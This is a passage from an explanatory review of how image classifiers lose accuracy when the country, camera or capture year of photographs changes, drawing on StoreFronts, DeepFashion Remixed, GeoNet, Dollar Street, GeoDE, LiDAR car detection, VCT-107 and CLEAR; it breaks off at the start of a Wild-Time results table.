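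- DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in the same paper, passes the picture through a second network that normally compresses or sharpens images. It damages that network's weights at random, so the picture comes out distorted but recognisable.

| Training | Reference error (%) | French error (%) | French gap | Old-camera gap | 2017 gap | 2018 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
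| ResNet-50 alone | 27.2 | 56.7 | 29.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Speckle noise | 28.5 | 57.4 | 28.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Style transfer | 29.9 | 59.3 | 29.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 59.1 | 28.6 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 55.4 | 28.8 | 1.4 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

Each gap is in percentage points above the same network's reference error. None of the methods helped much on France. AugMix did best, lowering the French error by 1.3 points, but it also lowered the reference error by 0.6, so the gap shrank by only 0.7. DeepAugment has the smallest French gap in the table, 28.6 points, but only because it raised the reference error by 3.3 points and the French error by 2.4, compared with no augmentation. Comparing training methods by gap alone can therefore favor a network that makes more errors on both French and reference images.

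The same methods do work on other kinds of shift. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and from 58.7% to 51.7% on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest two explanations for why the methods failed on French storefronts. Augmentation may mainly stop a network from relying on surface texture, which isn't the problem with French shops, or the existing methods may not be varied enough to imitate something like a change of architecture. The second explanation seems plausible, since none of the four methods makes an American shop look anything like a French one.

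The table's rows are five separately trained networks, so they also give a rough check on variation between training runs. The French gap ranges from 28.6 to 29.5 points and the camera gap from 0.7 to 1.4. The camera gap is always positive, which is mildly reassuring. But all five networks classified the same test pictures, so if the old-camera pictures happen to show shops that are slightly harder to classify, that will bias the camera gap in every row.

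### What changes between North America and France

The recorded attribute is country, but French and North American streets differ in many ways. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed different architecture and storefront designs. The signs are also in another language, and a network may use the shapes of common words such as "bank" or "pharmacy". It may also recognise the logos of North American chains, many of which have no shops in France. The training region includes Quebec, where shop signs are in French, but the researchers don't report how many pictures came from there.

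Any of these could produce most of the gap. Blurring the signs in the reference and French pictures and measuring both errors again would help test the effect of lettering. If the gap shrank a lot, the signs would be a likely cause. The published experiments include no test like this.

The mix of business types probably differs too. France may have more bakeries and fewer car washes or storage facilities per street, and some types are harder to recognise than others. Street View also doesn't photograph all buildings equally. *Coverage and Bias of Street View Imagery in Mapping the Urban Environment* (2024) compared street-level pictures of London with the city's actual buildings. Buildings used for traffic, community services, industry and business were among those that appeared most often. The mix of types in a street-view dataset can therefore differ from the mix in the city, and the difference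 may vary by country.

Reweighting by class would remove this part of the gap, but Hendrycks and colleagues publish neither the class mix nor the error for each type. A simple example still gives a rough idea of how much the mix could explain. Suppose half the reference pictures show easy types, with an error of 10%, and half show hard types, with an error of 44.4%, which gives the observed average of 27.2%. Even if every French picture showed a hard type, the error would rise only to 44.4%, well short of 56.7%. A more uneven spread of difficulty could get closer, but only if the French set consisted almost entirely of the few worst types, which is hard to believe of a sample of ordinary streets.

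The collection method may also have treated the two places differently. If the detector worked best on North American buildings, it may have missed the French storefronts that look least like them. The French set would then be too easy, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one. If the detector found those storefronts but drew the boxes badly, the French set would be too hard. Machine-learning models also helped assign the labels, so the labels could be worse in France for similar reasons.

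Hendrycks and colleagues didn't train a network on French shops, so they could not tell how much of the gap arises because the French pictures are harder and how much because they are unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity seems the more likely cause, given how different the buildings look, but the dataset provides no evidence for this. France is also the only new country in the test, and the gap may be quite different for other countries.

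### Two cameras and three years

Hendrycks and colleagues looked for visible signs of the camera and year in the pictures and found none that were "conspicuous and consistent". They suggest that this may explain the small gaps. The explanation is reasonable, but inspecting pictures by eye is a weak test of it. Networks can respond to faint patterns in noise or compression that people don't see, and people can easily notice a change in tint that doesn't affect the network.

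The small camera gap comes from comparing two systems that Google built to photograph streets for the same mapping service, and their pictures may go through similar processing. It doesn't show how the network would perform on pictures from a cheap phone, which is handheld and has a smaller lens and a different image signal processor.

The camera set also shows different shops from the reference set, and if those shops are easier to classify, they could hide a real camera effect of two or three points. Photographing the same shops with both cameras would measure that effect far better than adding more shops to the sample. The year sets have a similar problem. They keep the equipment fixed by using only pictures from the new system, but if that system was still rare in 2017, its pictures from that year may come from only a few cities.

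### Could someone repeat the test?

Hendrycks and colleagues could keep each version of the StoreFronts data for only 30 days. In the 2021 conference version of their paper, they give this as the reason they tested only augmentation on StoreFronts. On their other datasets, they also tried larger networks, self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of a picture to each other), and pretraining on a bigger collection. It is unknown whether any of these would have helped with the images from France.

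They wrote in 2020 that they were currently unable to release the pictures. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a dissertation by one of the paper's co-authors, repeats this. The project's code page, which survives as a copy in Ecosyste.ms' *ImageNet-R*, links to the artistic renditions and the blurry photographs and mentions code for the clothing experiments. The storefront pictures don't seem to have been released since, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the test with newer models. The 56.7% figure therefore applies to a 2015 network that learned to recognize shops from pictures taken in three countries. A current model trained on web pictures from around the world might have a much smaller gap, but that is a guess.

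A public replacement would need pictures with a recorded country, date and camera, and labels for the type of shop. The nearest candidate is probably *NUS Global Streetscapes*, which the Urban Analytics Lab at the National University of Singapore released in 2024. It contains 10 million street-level pictures from 688 cities, which volunteers uploaded to the platforms Mapillary and KartaView. Each picture comes with more than 300 attributes, including the camera, place, time, weather and type of road. The licence allows almost any use with attribution, so there would be no 30-day limit.

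The collection doesn't label business types. A researcher would have to find the storefronts, match each one to a business directory and check the results by hand. The coordinates give the position of the camera rather than the shop, so matching would also require the direction the camera faced. The lab warns that some of its labels are only about 70% accurate because models assigned them. This matters less for recorded facts such as the date.

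Changing one attribute at a time would be harder. The label files that the lab publishes on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, under the name NUS-UAL, illustrate the problem. The first twenty rows of one file cover pictures of the Spanish town of Tarazona de Aragón from three years, but each year's pictures were all taken on a single day (1 November 2016, 2 July 2017 and 5 August 2018). Comparing 2016 with 2018 would therefore also compare autumn with summer. The twenty pictures come from only four recordings, and those from the same recording share the light, the route and presumably the camera. Volunteers use their own equipment and choose their own streets, on foot, by bicycle or by car, so a change of camera will often also mean a change of street and mode of travel.

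Careful selection could reduce the problem. With 10 million pictures, a researcher could require the same month, the same means of transport and several contributors for each camera. But each extra condition leaves fewer pictures, and the camera and year gaps in StoreFronts were so small that repeating those tests would require tens of thousands of usable storefronts in each test set. A test of countries would be much easier, because a few hundred storefronts would be enough to detect a gap near 29.5 points.

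Mapillary Street-Level Sequences (Mapillary, 2020), another collection, shows the same places in pictures taken by different people, often at different times of day or in different seasons. This holds the buildings fixed, which StoreFronts doesn't. But the collection was made to train systems that recognise where a picture was taken, so its labels identify places, and it would need shop labels too. Even then, the camera, the light and the season would tend to change together.

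### DeepFashion Remixed

The second dataset from Hendrycks and colleagues applies the same design to clothes. Its pictures come from DeepFashion2, a collection with notes on how each garment appears. A network has to identify which of 13 garment types, such as trousers, skirts and long-sleeved tops, appear in each picture, and there can be more than one.

The four attributes are size (how much of the picture the garment fills), occlusion (how much of the garment is hidden), viewpoint (front, side or back, or not worn at all) and zoom (how far the photographer zoomed in). Only zoom is clearly a fact about the camera. Occlusion and viewpoint can describe what the picture shows, such as a hidden sleeve or a dress on a hanger.

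According to the text, the 48,000 training pictures have medium size, medium occlusion, a side or back view and no zoom. Each of the eight shifted test sets changes one of these values. The score is mean average precision, where higher is better.

| Test set | ResNet-50 score |
|---|---|
| Reference | 77.6 |
| Small items | 39.4 |
| Large items | 73.0 |
| Slight or no occlusion | 51.5 |
| Heavy occlusion | 41.2 |
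| Not worn | 50.5 |
| Side or back view (as the results label it) | 63.2 |
| Medium zoom | 48.7 |
| Large zoom | 73.3 |
| Average of the eight shifted sets | 55.1 |

Scores drop by 22.5 points on average, and by 38.2 for small items. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that changes in size and occlusion reduce scores the most. This is true for small and heavily hidden garments, but the two size sets have an average score of 56.2, almost the same as the 56.9 for the two viewpoint sets.

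Some of the scores are strange. The score falls by 26.1 points on garments that nothing hides, although these should be easier to recognise than half-hidden ones. It falls by 28.9 points at medium zoom but by only 4.3 at large zoom, which is further from the training pictures. If zoom were the problem, the network would normally do worse as the zoom increased. The way the score works may explain part of this.

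To calculate average precision for skirts, the researcher ranks all the pictures by how strongly the network predicts a skirt. At each picture that really contains a skirt, the precision is the share of skirt pictures among those ranked so far. Average precision is the mean of these values, and mean average precision is the mean over all garment types. If a ranking of five pictures has skirts in first and third place, the precision is 1 at the first skirt and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 83%. Adding a copy of every picture without a skirt next to the original moves the second skirt to fourth place, which lowers the precision there to 2/4 and the average precision to 75%. The average precision drops only because skirts have become rarer, since the network is as good at telling them from other clothes as before.

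The effect can be very large for rare classes. In an invented example, a network flags 80% of the pictures with skirts and 10% of those without. If half of all pictures contain a skirt, 89% of the flagged pictures do, but that share falls to 14% if only one picture in fifty contains a skirt. Basart reports a real case of low precision from a different task, finding unexpected objects in simulated street scenes. His best detector scored a pixel on such an object higher than an ordinary pixel 89.3% of the time, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision, was only 10.6%. He attributes the low values on this measure to the objects' rarity.

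The clothing test sets very probably contain different mixes of garments. A small item is more likely to be a pair of shorts than a long dress, and zooming in makes a garment fill more of the picture. To change the zoom while keeping the size at medium, the researchers had to pick zoomed-in pictures in which the garment still isn't large, and these may well show other kinds of clothes. Holding one attribute fixed can therefore change the class mix, which may explain the strange result for medium zoom. No one can correct for this from the published results, because the researchers don't report scores for each garment or how common each one is. A measure that doesn't depend on how common a class is, like the 89.3% above, would have avoided the problem.

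The paper is inconsistent about the training viewpoint. The main text gives it as side or back and lists front view among the shifted sets, as does the appendix. But the results table has a column for side or back view and none for front view, which would make sense only if the training pictures were frontal. The 63.2 could therefore be the score for a change from side or back to front, or for the reverse.

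The appendix also names nine test sets but gives only eight sizes, one of which is 480 pictures. If the sizes are otherwise in order, the 480-picture set is either the one with large items or the one with the changed viewpoint. With 480 pictures across 13 garment types, a rare type may have only a few examples, and one badly ranked picture would then move its score by several points.

Because the clothing data had no time limit, the researchers could test more than augmentation. A larger network, self-attention, pretraining and five kinds of augmentation all left the average drop between 22.1 and 23.4 points. Random erasure, an augmentation that deletes rectangles from the training pictures to imitate hidden clothes, raised the score for heavy occlusion only from 41.2 to 42.6. Style transfer, which hides nothing, raised it to 43.2. However, pretraining on about 14 million labelled pictures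 raised the score for unworn clothes from 50.5 to 63.0, four times the average improvement on the shifted sets. Perhaps the larger collection contained more clothes without people in them.

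## Country: what a change of place brings with it

ResNet-50's error was 29.5 points higher on French storefronts than on North American ones, but it was not possible to tell from the test which difference between the two places was responsible, or whether France was typical. Other researchers have compared places using web photographs, photographs of people's homes and commissioned photographs. Income, neighbourhood or camera may change along with the country in all these studies, but some provide more evidence about the causes.

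### Backgrounds, objects and class mix

*GeoNet* (Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker, 2023) compares the United States with Asia in two tests that use Flickr photographs with GPS positions. In GeoPlaces, a network has to name the type of scene, such as a kitchen or a marketplace, from a list of 205. In GeoImNet, it has to name the object from a list of 600. Each has separate training and test sets for the two regions.

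They treat a picture x as a foreground f, which contains the main objects, and a background b. They also assume that the two are independent within a class y. The joint distribution of pictures and labels is then

P(x, y) = P(b | y) · P(f | y) · P(y).

Context shift is a change in P(b | y), such as living rooms with different floors and walls. Design shift is a change in P(f | y), such as candles or castles that look different. Label shift, which the paper calls prior shift, is a change in P(y), such as monasteries being common in the Asian pictures and baseball stadiums in the American ones. The independence assumption is doubtful, since an old-fashioned stove usually stands in an old-fashioned kitchen. The formula also has no term for the camera, so a difference in colour or noise would count as context or design.

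Kalluri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each region and tested it on both. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Test | Training pictures | US test pictures | Asian test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoPlaces | US | 56.4 | 36.3 |
| GeoPlaces | Asian | 21.0 | 49.6 |
| GeoImNet | US | 56.4 | 37.0 |
| GeoImNet | Asian | 40.4 | 60.4 |

The US-trained networks lost 20.1 points on Asian scenes and 19.4 on Asian objects. Comparing them with the Asian-trained networks separates the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. On Asian scenes, training on Asian pictures gave 13.4 points more than training on US ones, which leaves 6.7 points of the loss for difficulty. On Asian objects, the gain was 23.4 points, more than the entire loss, so the Asian pictures were 4 points easier than the US ones. The Asian-trained network had 69,000 training pictures, fewer than half as many as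 the US-trained one.

The 13.4-point estimate for scenes is probably too low, because most of the Asian training labels came from Flickr users' tags, which are less reliable than the human labels on the US pictures. The paper reports the same US accuracy, 56.35%, for both tests. This may be a coincidence or a copying mistake, but it doesn't affect the estimates of unfamiliarity, which use only the Asian test pictures.

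Kalluri and colleagues made a balanced version with 200 to 300 pictures per class to remove label shift. The gap fell to 12.9 points for scenes and 15.4 for objects. The class mix therefore seems to explain about 7 of the 20 points for scenes and 4 of the 19 for objects. These shares are rough, because the balanced version also has less training data and only about three quarters of the classes.

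The evidence on context and design is weaker. When Kalluri and colleagues sorted the objects into nine groups, accuracy fell least for food, such as bottled water and ice cream, which looks much the same in both regions. It fell more for animals, which live in different surroundings, and for equipment such as brooms and sewing machines, which differ in design. They also made heat maps of the parts of a picture that most influenced a prediction. In one case the network relied on the background and mistook a kitchen for an art studio. In another it located an oil lamp correctly but called it a bouquet. No one tested objects from one region against backgrounds from the other, so the separate effects of context and design are unknown.

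Attempts to close the gap without labels from the new region failed. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network on labelled pictures from one place and unlabelled pictures from another, often by making the network's features for the two sets similar. Kalluri and colleagues tried eight such methods on both tests and in both directions, and in all 32 cases the network did worse than one with no adaptation. From US to Asian scenes, the best method reached 34.7%, compared with 36.3% without adaptation. The same methods work well on a benchmark whose pictures differ mostly in style. Label shift, a difference in how often each class appears, may be part of the reason. If one region's pictures show many markets and the other's show many stadiums, making the two sets' features similar can push the features of markets towards those of stadiums.

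Pretraining on a large collection raised accuracy but didn't remove the gap either. Kalluri and colleagues took large networks pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures or 400 million captioned images and trained them further on US photographs. These networks still did worse on photographs from Asia than the same networks trained further on Asian photographs.

### Photographs from people's homes

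Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of ordinary household things, such as soap, stoves and toothbrushes, from homes around the world. Each photograph comes with the home's country and the family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested commercial image-recognition services on 20,455 of the photographs, in 117 classes. At the time, the collection covered 264 homes in 54 countries.

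DeVries and colleagues tested the February 2019 versions of Amazon Rekognition, Clarifai, Google Cloud Vision, IBM Watson and Microsoft Azure, and a ResNet-101 network trained on public data. Each service has its own vocabulary, so human annotators judged whether any of its top five answers matched the Dollar Street label. All the annotators lived in the United States, which may have biased the results, though the researchers believed the effect was very small.

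Average accuracy across the six systems was about 10 points lower for homes with less than $50 a month than for homes with more than $3,500, and about 15 points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. All six systems labeled a picture of soap from a home in Nepal as food. These figures are for products from early 2019, and the suppliers may have replaced the models since.

The gaps by income and by country overlap, because many of the poorest homes are in the poorest countries. To separate them, DeVries and colleagues repeated the income analysis on the 2,221 pictures from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income, so country can't explain the whole income gap. But the size of the income effect within India is uncertain, because each income band had only about 200 pictures. With accuracy near 75%, the difference between two bands has a margin of error of about 8.5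 points, and more if pictures from the same home tend to fail together. The separate effect of country is even less certain, because DeVries and colleagues didn't compare countries at the same income.

In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) looked for the visual differences behind these gaps. Annotators compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures of the same class, then chose how it differed from a list of 16 factors such as pose, colour and texture. They chose texture for 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes.

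The researchers then tested several models, including CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. CLIP's accuracy dropped by 25.7% from high to low incomes. For each factor, they calculated how much more common it was among a model's errors than among all pictures. Texture, partly hidden objects and dark lighting were most strongly associated with the gaps.

Part of this association may come from how the "typical" pictures were chosen. They were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence, so a picture that differs from them is likely to be hard for a network anyway. A training experiment gives better evidence about texture. A model trained to rely less on texture gained 4.1% on low-income pictures that annotators had marked for texture, compared with 0.8% on all pictures.

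The labels may also explain some of the gap. Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by its use, so "refrigerator" can mean pots a family uses to keep food cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) adds a second label with the object's usual name. For example, a straw mat labeled "bed" also gets the label "straw mat", so a classifier that answers "mat" can be scored as correct.

Gustafson and colleagues checked whether people in different regions understand the labels differently. Their annotators had disputed 18.1% of the labels, so they showed those pictures to a second group from six countries. People from the picture's own region rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and people from elsewhere rejected it 46.8% of the time, so regional differences in meaning seem unimportant. But the check doesn't rule out that disputed labels are more common for pictures from poor homes, which would still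 widen the gap between income groups.

### Newer models and larger training sets

Newer models have narrowed these gaps but not closed them. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced an encoder, a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of numbers for use in other tasks, and compared it with two older encoders by income group and region. The photographs are almost certainly from Dollar Street, since the income groups and regions match that dataset's. The table shows accuracy in percent.

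| Encoder | Low income | High income | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 86.6 | 65.9 | 85.6 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 74.0 | 89.7 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 76.7 | 90.7 |

From SEERv2 to DINOv3, the income gap shrank from 26.9 to 21.3 points and the gap between Europe and Africa from 19.7 to 14.0. However, the error rate for low-income homes rose slightly relative to that for high-income homes, from 3.0 times as high with SEERv2 to 3.3 times as high with DINOv3.

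*STAMP* (2026), which predicts how well models will do on unfamiliar data, reports the opposite trend on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures. The models it ranked higher gained more points on high-income homes than on low-income ones. The trends may differ because the three encoders in the table were already close to 90% on high-income homes and had little room to improve. The STAMP sample also leaves out the poorest homes, since its lowest income is $210 a month.

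More training data helps only a little. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained the same model on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs, with the same amount of computation each time. Its error on Dollar Street was 50.0%, 48.6% and 47.4% respectively. These figures aren't comparable with DINOv3's much lower errors because the two tests differ in method. When the researchers extrapolated to unlimited training, the error levelled off at about 44%. Ambiguous labels or a weakness of the model could explain the remaining error.

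The choice of training pictures probably contributes to the gaps. DeVries and colleagues mapped the Flickr photographs in ImageNet and two other collections and found far too few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. English search terms make this worse, because searching for the Hindi word for "wedding" returns very different pictures. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) used place names in captions to study three newer image-text collections and also found large disparities between regions. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues report that a common quality filter, which keeps the pictures that CLIP matches best with their captions, removes some cultural variety even from very large collections.

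Models that answer questions in words are also more accurate for some countries than for others. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions about everyday culture. On the questions with pictures, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 95.3% correctly for China and 67.4% for Algeria. On one set of questions without pictures, average accuracy across all models ranged from 66.0% for the United Kingdom to 43.8% for Ethiopia. Camera differences can't explain a gap on questions without pictures, so the models must also have learned less about some places. These results come from encoders and fairly small models, and may not hold for the large commercial models of 2026.

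### Asking for the photograph

Another problem with using web photographs to compare countries is that people choose what to post. They seldom post pictures of dustbins, and their choices may differ between countries. If people in one country mostly post new stoves and people in another mostly post picturesque old ones, a classifier will show a gap in accuracy that wouldn't exist for ordinary kitchens.

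For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people in six world regions to take new photographs of requested objects, such as a stove or a bag, with a single app. The collection has 61,940 pictures in 40 classes and cost $1.08 per picture. Each class has roughly the same number of pictures in every region, so label shift is small. The stoves look more used than those in ImageNet, as one would expect if people photographed whatever they had at home.

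GeoDE's instructions also asked for a sharp, well-lit, unobstructed object that filled at least a quarter of the frame. Its pictures therefore have little of the dark lighting and few of the hidden objects that Gustafson and colleagues associated with errors in Dollar Street. GeoDE's workers also had phones and had signed up with a data-collection company, which is probably not true of the poorest families in Dollar Street. Both differences may make GeoDE's regional gaps smaller than they would be in everyday use.

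The table gives percent accuracy for CLIP and for two versions of another network. One version learned the classes only from ImageNet pictures, and the other learned them from the same number of pictures, mostly from GeoDE.

| Model | Africa | East Asia | South-East Asia | Americas | West Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 78.7 | 79.9 | 81.9 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet only | 62.7 | 63.3 | 67.3 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
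| ImageNet and GeoDE | 86.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 89.1 | 88.2 | 90.0 |

The accuracy gap between Europe and Africa is 7.1 points for CLIP and 7.2 for the network trained only on ImageNet. Adding GeoDE pictures to the training set reduced the second gap to 3.3 points. Accuracy rose by 24.0 points on African pictures, but also by 20.1 on European ones. Most of the gain therefore has little to do with under-represented regions, and probably comes from learning what GeoDE photographs look like. Some of the gain carried over to Dollar Street, where average accuracy on 13 classes rose from 60% to 69%.

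The regional averages hide large differences between objects. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but only 67% in East Asia, and 88% of fences in Europe but about 60% in Africa and South-East Asia. To see whether chance could explain such differences, Ramaswamy and colleagues repeatedly divided each object's pictures at random into six groups. In 31 of the 40 classes, accuracy in the best or worst region fell outside the 95% range of these random groups. This remained true for 21 classes after a correction for testing 40 of them.

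### The size of a car

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) identified a specific cause and measured its effect. They studied systems that find cars and draw a three-dimensional box around each one. The data come from LiDAR, a laser scanner that records the surroundings as a cloud of points rather than a photograph.

A detector trained on scans from the area around Karlsruhe had an average precision of 11.9% on nearby, fully visible cars in Waymo's data from three American cities, compared with 85.3% for the same type of detector trained on the Waymo data. A predicted box counted as correct only if the volume it shared with the true box was more than 0.7 of the total volume the two covered. Wang, Chen and colleagues lowered this threshold in tests on the German scans. Below about 0.4, detectors trained elsewhere did as well as the local one, which means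 they were finding the cars but drawing the boxes inaccurately.

Cars are larger in the United States than in Germany. The best-selling vehicle in the United States is a pickup truck about 5 metres long, while the best-selling car in Germany is about 4 metres long. Suppose a detector puts a box in the right place but makes it 20% too small in length, 10% in width and 10% in height. The overlap is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.65, so the box counts as wrong. When boxes are compared from above, height doesn't matter, so the overlap is 0.72 and the box counts as right. This fits the German detector's much better score when boxes are compared from above, 45.2%.

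To correct for size, the researchers enlarged the cars and their boxes in the German scans by the difference in average car size between the two places, then trained the detector a little more. Its score rose from 11.9% to 53.3%, recovering 41.4 of the 73.4 lost points. The extra training used no American scans, but the researchers took the average American car size from the labelled boxes in the Waymo data. When they gave every detected car its true size, the score was 77.1%. Adding the average difference to the predicted boxes gave only 16.2%, probably because the detector already enlarged its boxes somewhat for larger cars.

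The two collections also differ in scanner, weather and time of day, so the original drop isn't due to country alone. But the correction changed only the cars in the training data, so it is good evidence that car size caused much of the drop. It worked less well on scans from Boston and Singapore, where it raised the score from 13.3% to 23.9%, while a detector trained on data from those cities scored 38.1%.

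Those scans came from a scanner with 32 laser beams instead of 64, which records fewer points. A detector trained on them scored 73.4% on its own test set but 78.8% on the Waymo cars, both measured from above. The sparse scans therefore seem harder for any detector, although they were good enough for training one. A similar difference between cameras would lower scores because the images are harder, not because they are unfamiliar.

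### How much could the camera explain?

The capture pipeline probably explains only a small part of the country gaps in photographs. The best evidence comes from StoreFronts, where the gap for France was large even though the recorded camera system stayed the same, and changing only the camera system made little difference.

The differences between classes also suggest that worse cameras alone don't explain the regional gaps. If cameras in Asia simply produced worse pictures, GeoNet should show similar drops for food and equipment, and GeoDE's regional gaps should be similar for stoves and other objects. This argument isn't conclusive, because noise or blur can harm some classes more than others. Gustafson and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy and resolution in dots per inch on Dollar Street, but that measure doesn't capture noise or blur.

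Some causes involve both the scene and the camera. A poor home may have weak lighting, which makes the picture noisier. GeoDE's workers used one app but presumably their own phones, and popular phone models differ between regions. Sending the same few phones to every region would be a simple way to separate the effect of the phone from that of the place.

With street pictures, which roads are photographed may matter more than the camera. In *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data*, Alpherts, Ghebreab and Van Noord (2025) compared Google Street View and Mapillary pictures in 28 cities with what equal coverage of every road would give. Even cities with good coverage could be uneven. Los Angeles had Google Street View pictures from nearly everywhere, but far more from some neighbourhoods than others. Reykjavik's coverage was close to equal. In Dakar, almost all the Mapillary pictures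 came from the western part of the city.

Comparing two cities can therefore also mean comparing busy roads in one with quiet streets in the other. In Johannesburg, Alpherts and colleagues found that household income described the distribution of Google's pictures about as well as equal road coverage did, so income may also change with the city. Taking the same number of pictures from each neighbourhood would correct the uneven coverage. But if a researcher uses the latest picture at each location, neighbourhoods the camera car rarely visits will contribute older pictures, and the comparison will mix place with capture year.

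## Capture year: does a model decay as photographs get newer?

The capture year is one number in the metadata, but many things change with it. Between 2007 and 2020, laptops became thinner and cars changed shape. Many people swapped a compact camera for a phone, which processes pictures differently. Photo-sharing sites gained and lost users, and some subjects became more common in the uploads. Any of these changes can make a classifier trained on old photographs do worse on new ones.

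### Capture date and upload date

A photograph can also have two dates, the capture date recorded by the camera and the upload date recorded by the website. These may be minutes apart for a phone snapshot, but a print from 1985 scanned and uploaded in 2012 has an upload date 27 years later than its capture date.

The main Flickr benchmarks for changes over time use the upload date. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022) sorted 7.8 million pictures by upload date, although its source collection, YFCC100M, records capture dates too. *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data* (Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues, 2025) also used upload dates for its dataset, VCT-107.

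Old pictures uploaded in a late period probably make the measured decay too small. If a fifth of the late uploads are old and the classifier makes no extra errors on them, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8. Scans may be harder to classify for other reasons, which would make the measured gap larger. The upload date is still the right one for a company that classifies whatever its users upload, but it is a poor guide to how the world or its cameras changed.

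Capture dates are sometimes wrong too. When Tan checked a published index of Google Street View pictures against Google's records, the dates differed for 2.0% of the panoramas that were still available.

### VCT-107: five periods, tested in both directions

VCT-107 contains 951,176 photographs in 107 classes, including lions and laptops. Pégeot and colleagues divided them into five periods: 2007–2008, 2010–2011, 2013–2014, 2016–2017 and 2019–2020. They also collected pictures from 2022–2023 but dropped them because most classes had too few, which suggests that the number of uploads to one site can change a lot over time.

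Every period has a test set with 80 pictures per class, or 8,560 in all, so a change in class mix can't cause a gap. The training sets are either imbalanced, with all of a period's training pictures, or balanced, with the same number per class, at most 200.

In the imbalanced tests, accuracy varied most across periods for a small network trained from scratch. It varied less when the same network was first trained on ImageNet, and least when the researchers trained only a final layer on features from the encoder DINOv2. The balanced tests compared five encoders, again with only a final layer trained. The table omits one of them, a larger version of CLIP.

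| Encoder | Pretraining pictures | Largest accuracy drop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 9.0 |
| DINOv2 | Large unlabelled collection | 7.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | 6.7 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | Pictures with captions | 5.5 |

Accuracy generally fell further as the time between training and test pictures grew. DINOv2's accuracy dropped by an average of 3.8% over the periods it hadn't trained on. With only 20 training pictures per class, the average drop was 2.0%, but accuracy was lower in every period.

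The decline also occurred when the test pictures were older than the training pictures. This helps to separate unfamiliar photographs from harder ones. With e(s→t) again for the error of a model trained on period s and tested on period t, the average of the two gaps is

½{[e(a→a′) − e(a→a)] + [e(a′→a) − e(a′→a′)]}.

Averaging the error gaps from both directions cancels any constant difference in difficulty, because each test period is added once and subtracted once. In an invented example, a model trained on early pictures has 6 points more error on late pictures than on early ones, and a model trained on late pictures has 3 points more error on early pictures than on late ones. Unfamiliarity then accounts for 4.5 points in each direction, and the late pictures are 1.5 points harder. The 3.8% average for DINOv2 also uses every period for both training and testing, so harder new photographs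 can't explain it.

It is less clear why the photographs were unfamiliar. The losses were larger for things people make than for animals and plants. People presumably photographed both with much the same cameras, so new designs probably explain part of the decline. But animals and plants were also the easiest classes, so a decline would have been harder to see there. For every topic, including animals, the features of photographs from two periods also grew further apart as the interval between the periods increased. New cameras or changes in how people frame pictures could be responsible. Pégeot and colleagues list cameras, lighting and the location and background of Flickr's users among the factors that change with time, but their tests don't separate these factors.

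The date is controlled only for the pictures used to train the final layer. DINOv2 and CLIP probably learned their features from many pictures as recent as those in the later test periods, so an encoder trained only on older pictures might lose more accuracy.

### CLEAR: an old encoder and changing classes

Lin and colleagues divided CLEAR's pictures, uploaded from 2004 to 2014, into eleven equal groups by upload date. To control the age of the encoder's training data, they trained the encoder without labels on the oldest group, then trained classifiers on labelled pictures from the other ten. Each group has 300 labelled pictures per class. The ten main classes include computers, cameras, dresses and cosplay, which the researchers chose because their appearance changes. An eleventh class holds background pictures.

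A classifier trained on the first labelled group was 90% accurate on that group and 82% accurate on the tenth. Each test set had about 990 pictures, so the margin of error on the eight-point drop is roughly three points. Accuracy fell by about one point from one group to the next with the pretrained encoder, and by about two points for most networks trained from scratch.

The eight points probably overstate decay for ordinary classes, since the researchers picked classes that change. But their way of finding pictures may have understated it. They used CLIP to select the 0.1% of pictures that best matched each class description, then paid crowd workers to remove mistakes, so unusual new designs may have ranked too low to be selected. CLEAR also lacks VCT-107's two-way comparison, because most of the models for later groups had already trained on earlier ones. Some of the drop could therefore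 come from harder pictures.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) trains on a 100-class version, one year at a time in chronological order.

### Wild-Time: which tasks decay least

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) extends the comparison beyond photographs. It has six tasks, each with earlier data for training and later data for testing. The scores below are accuracy in percent, except for hospital deaths, where the score is the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived.

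| Task | Earlier years | Later years | Gap |
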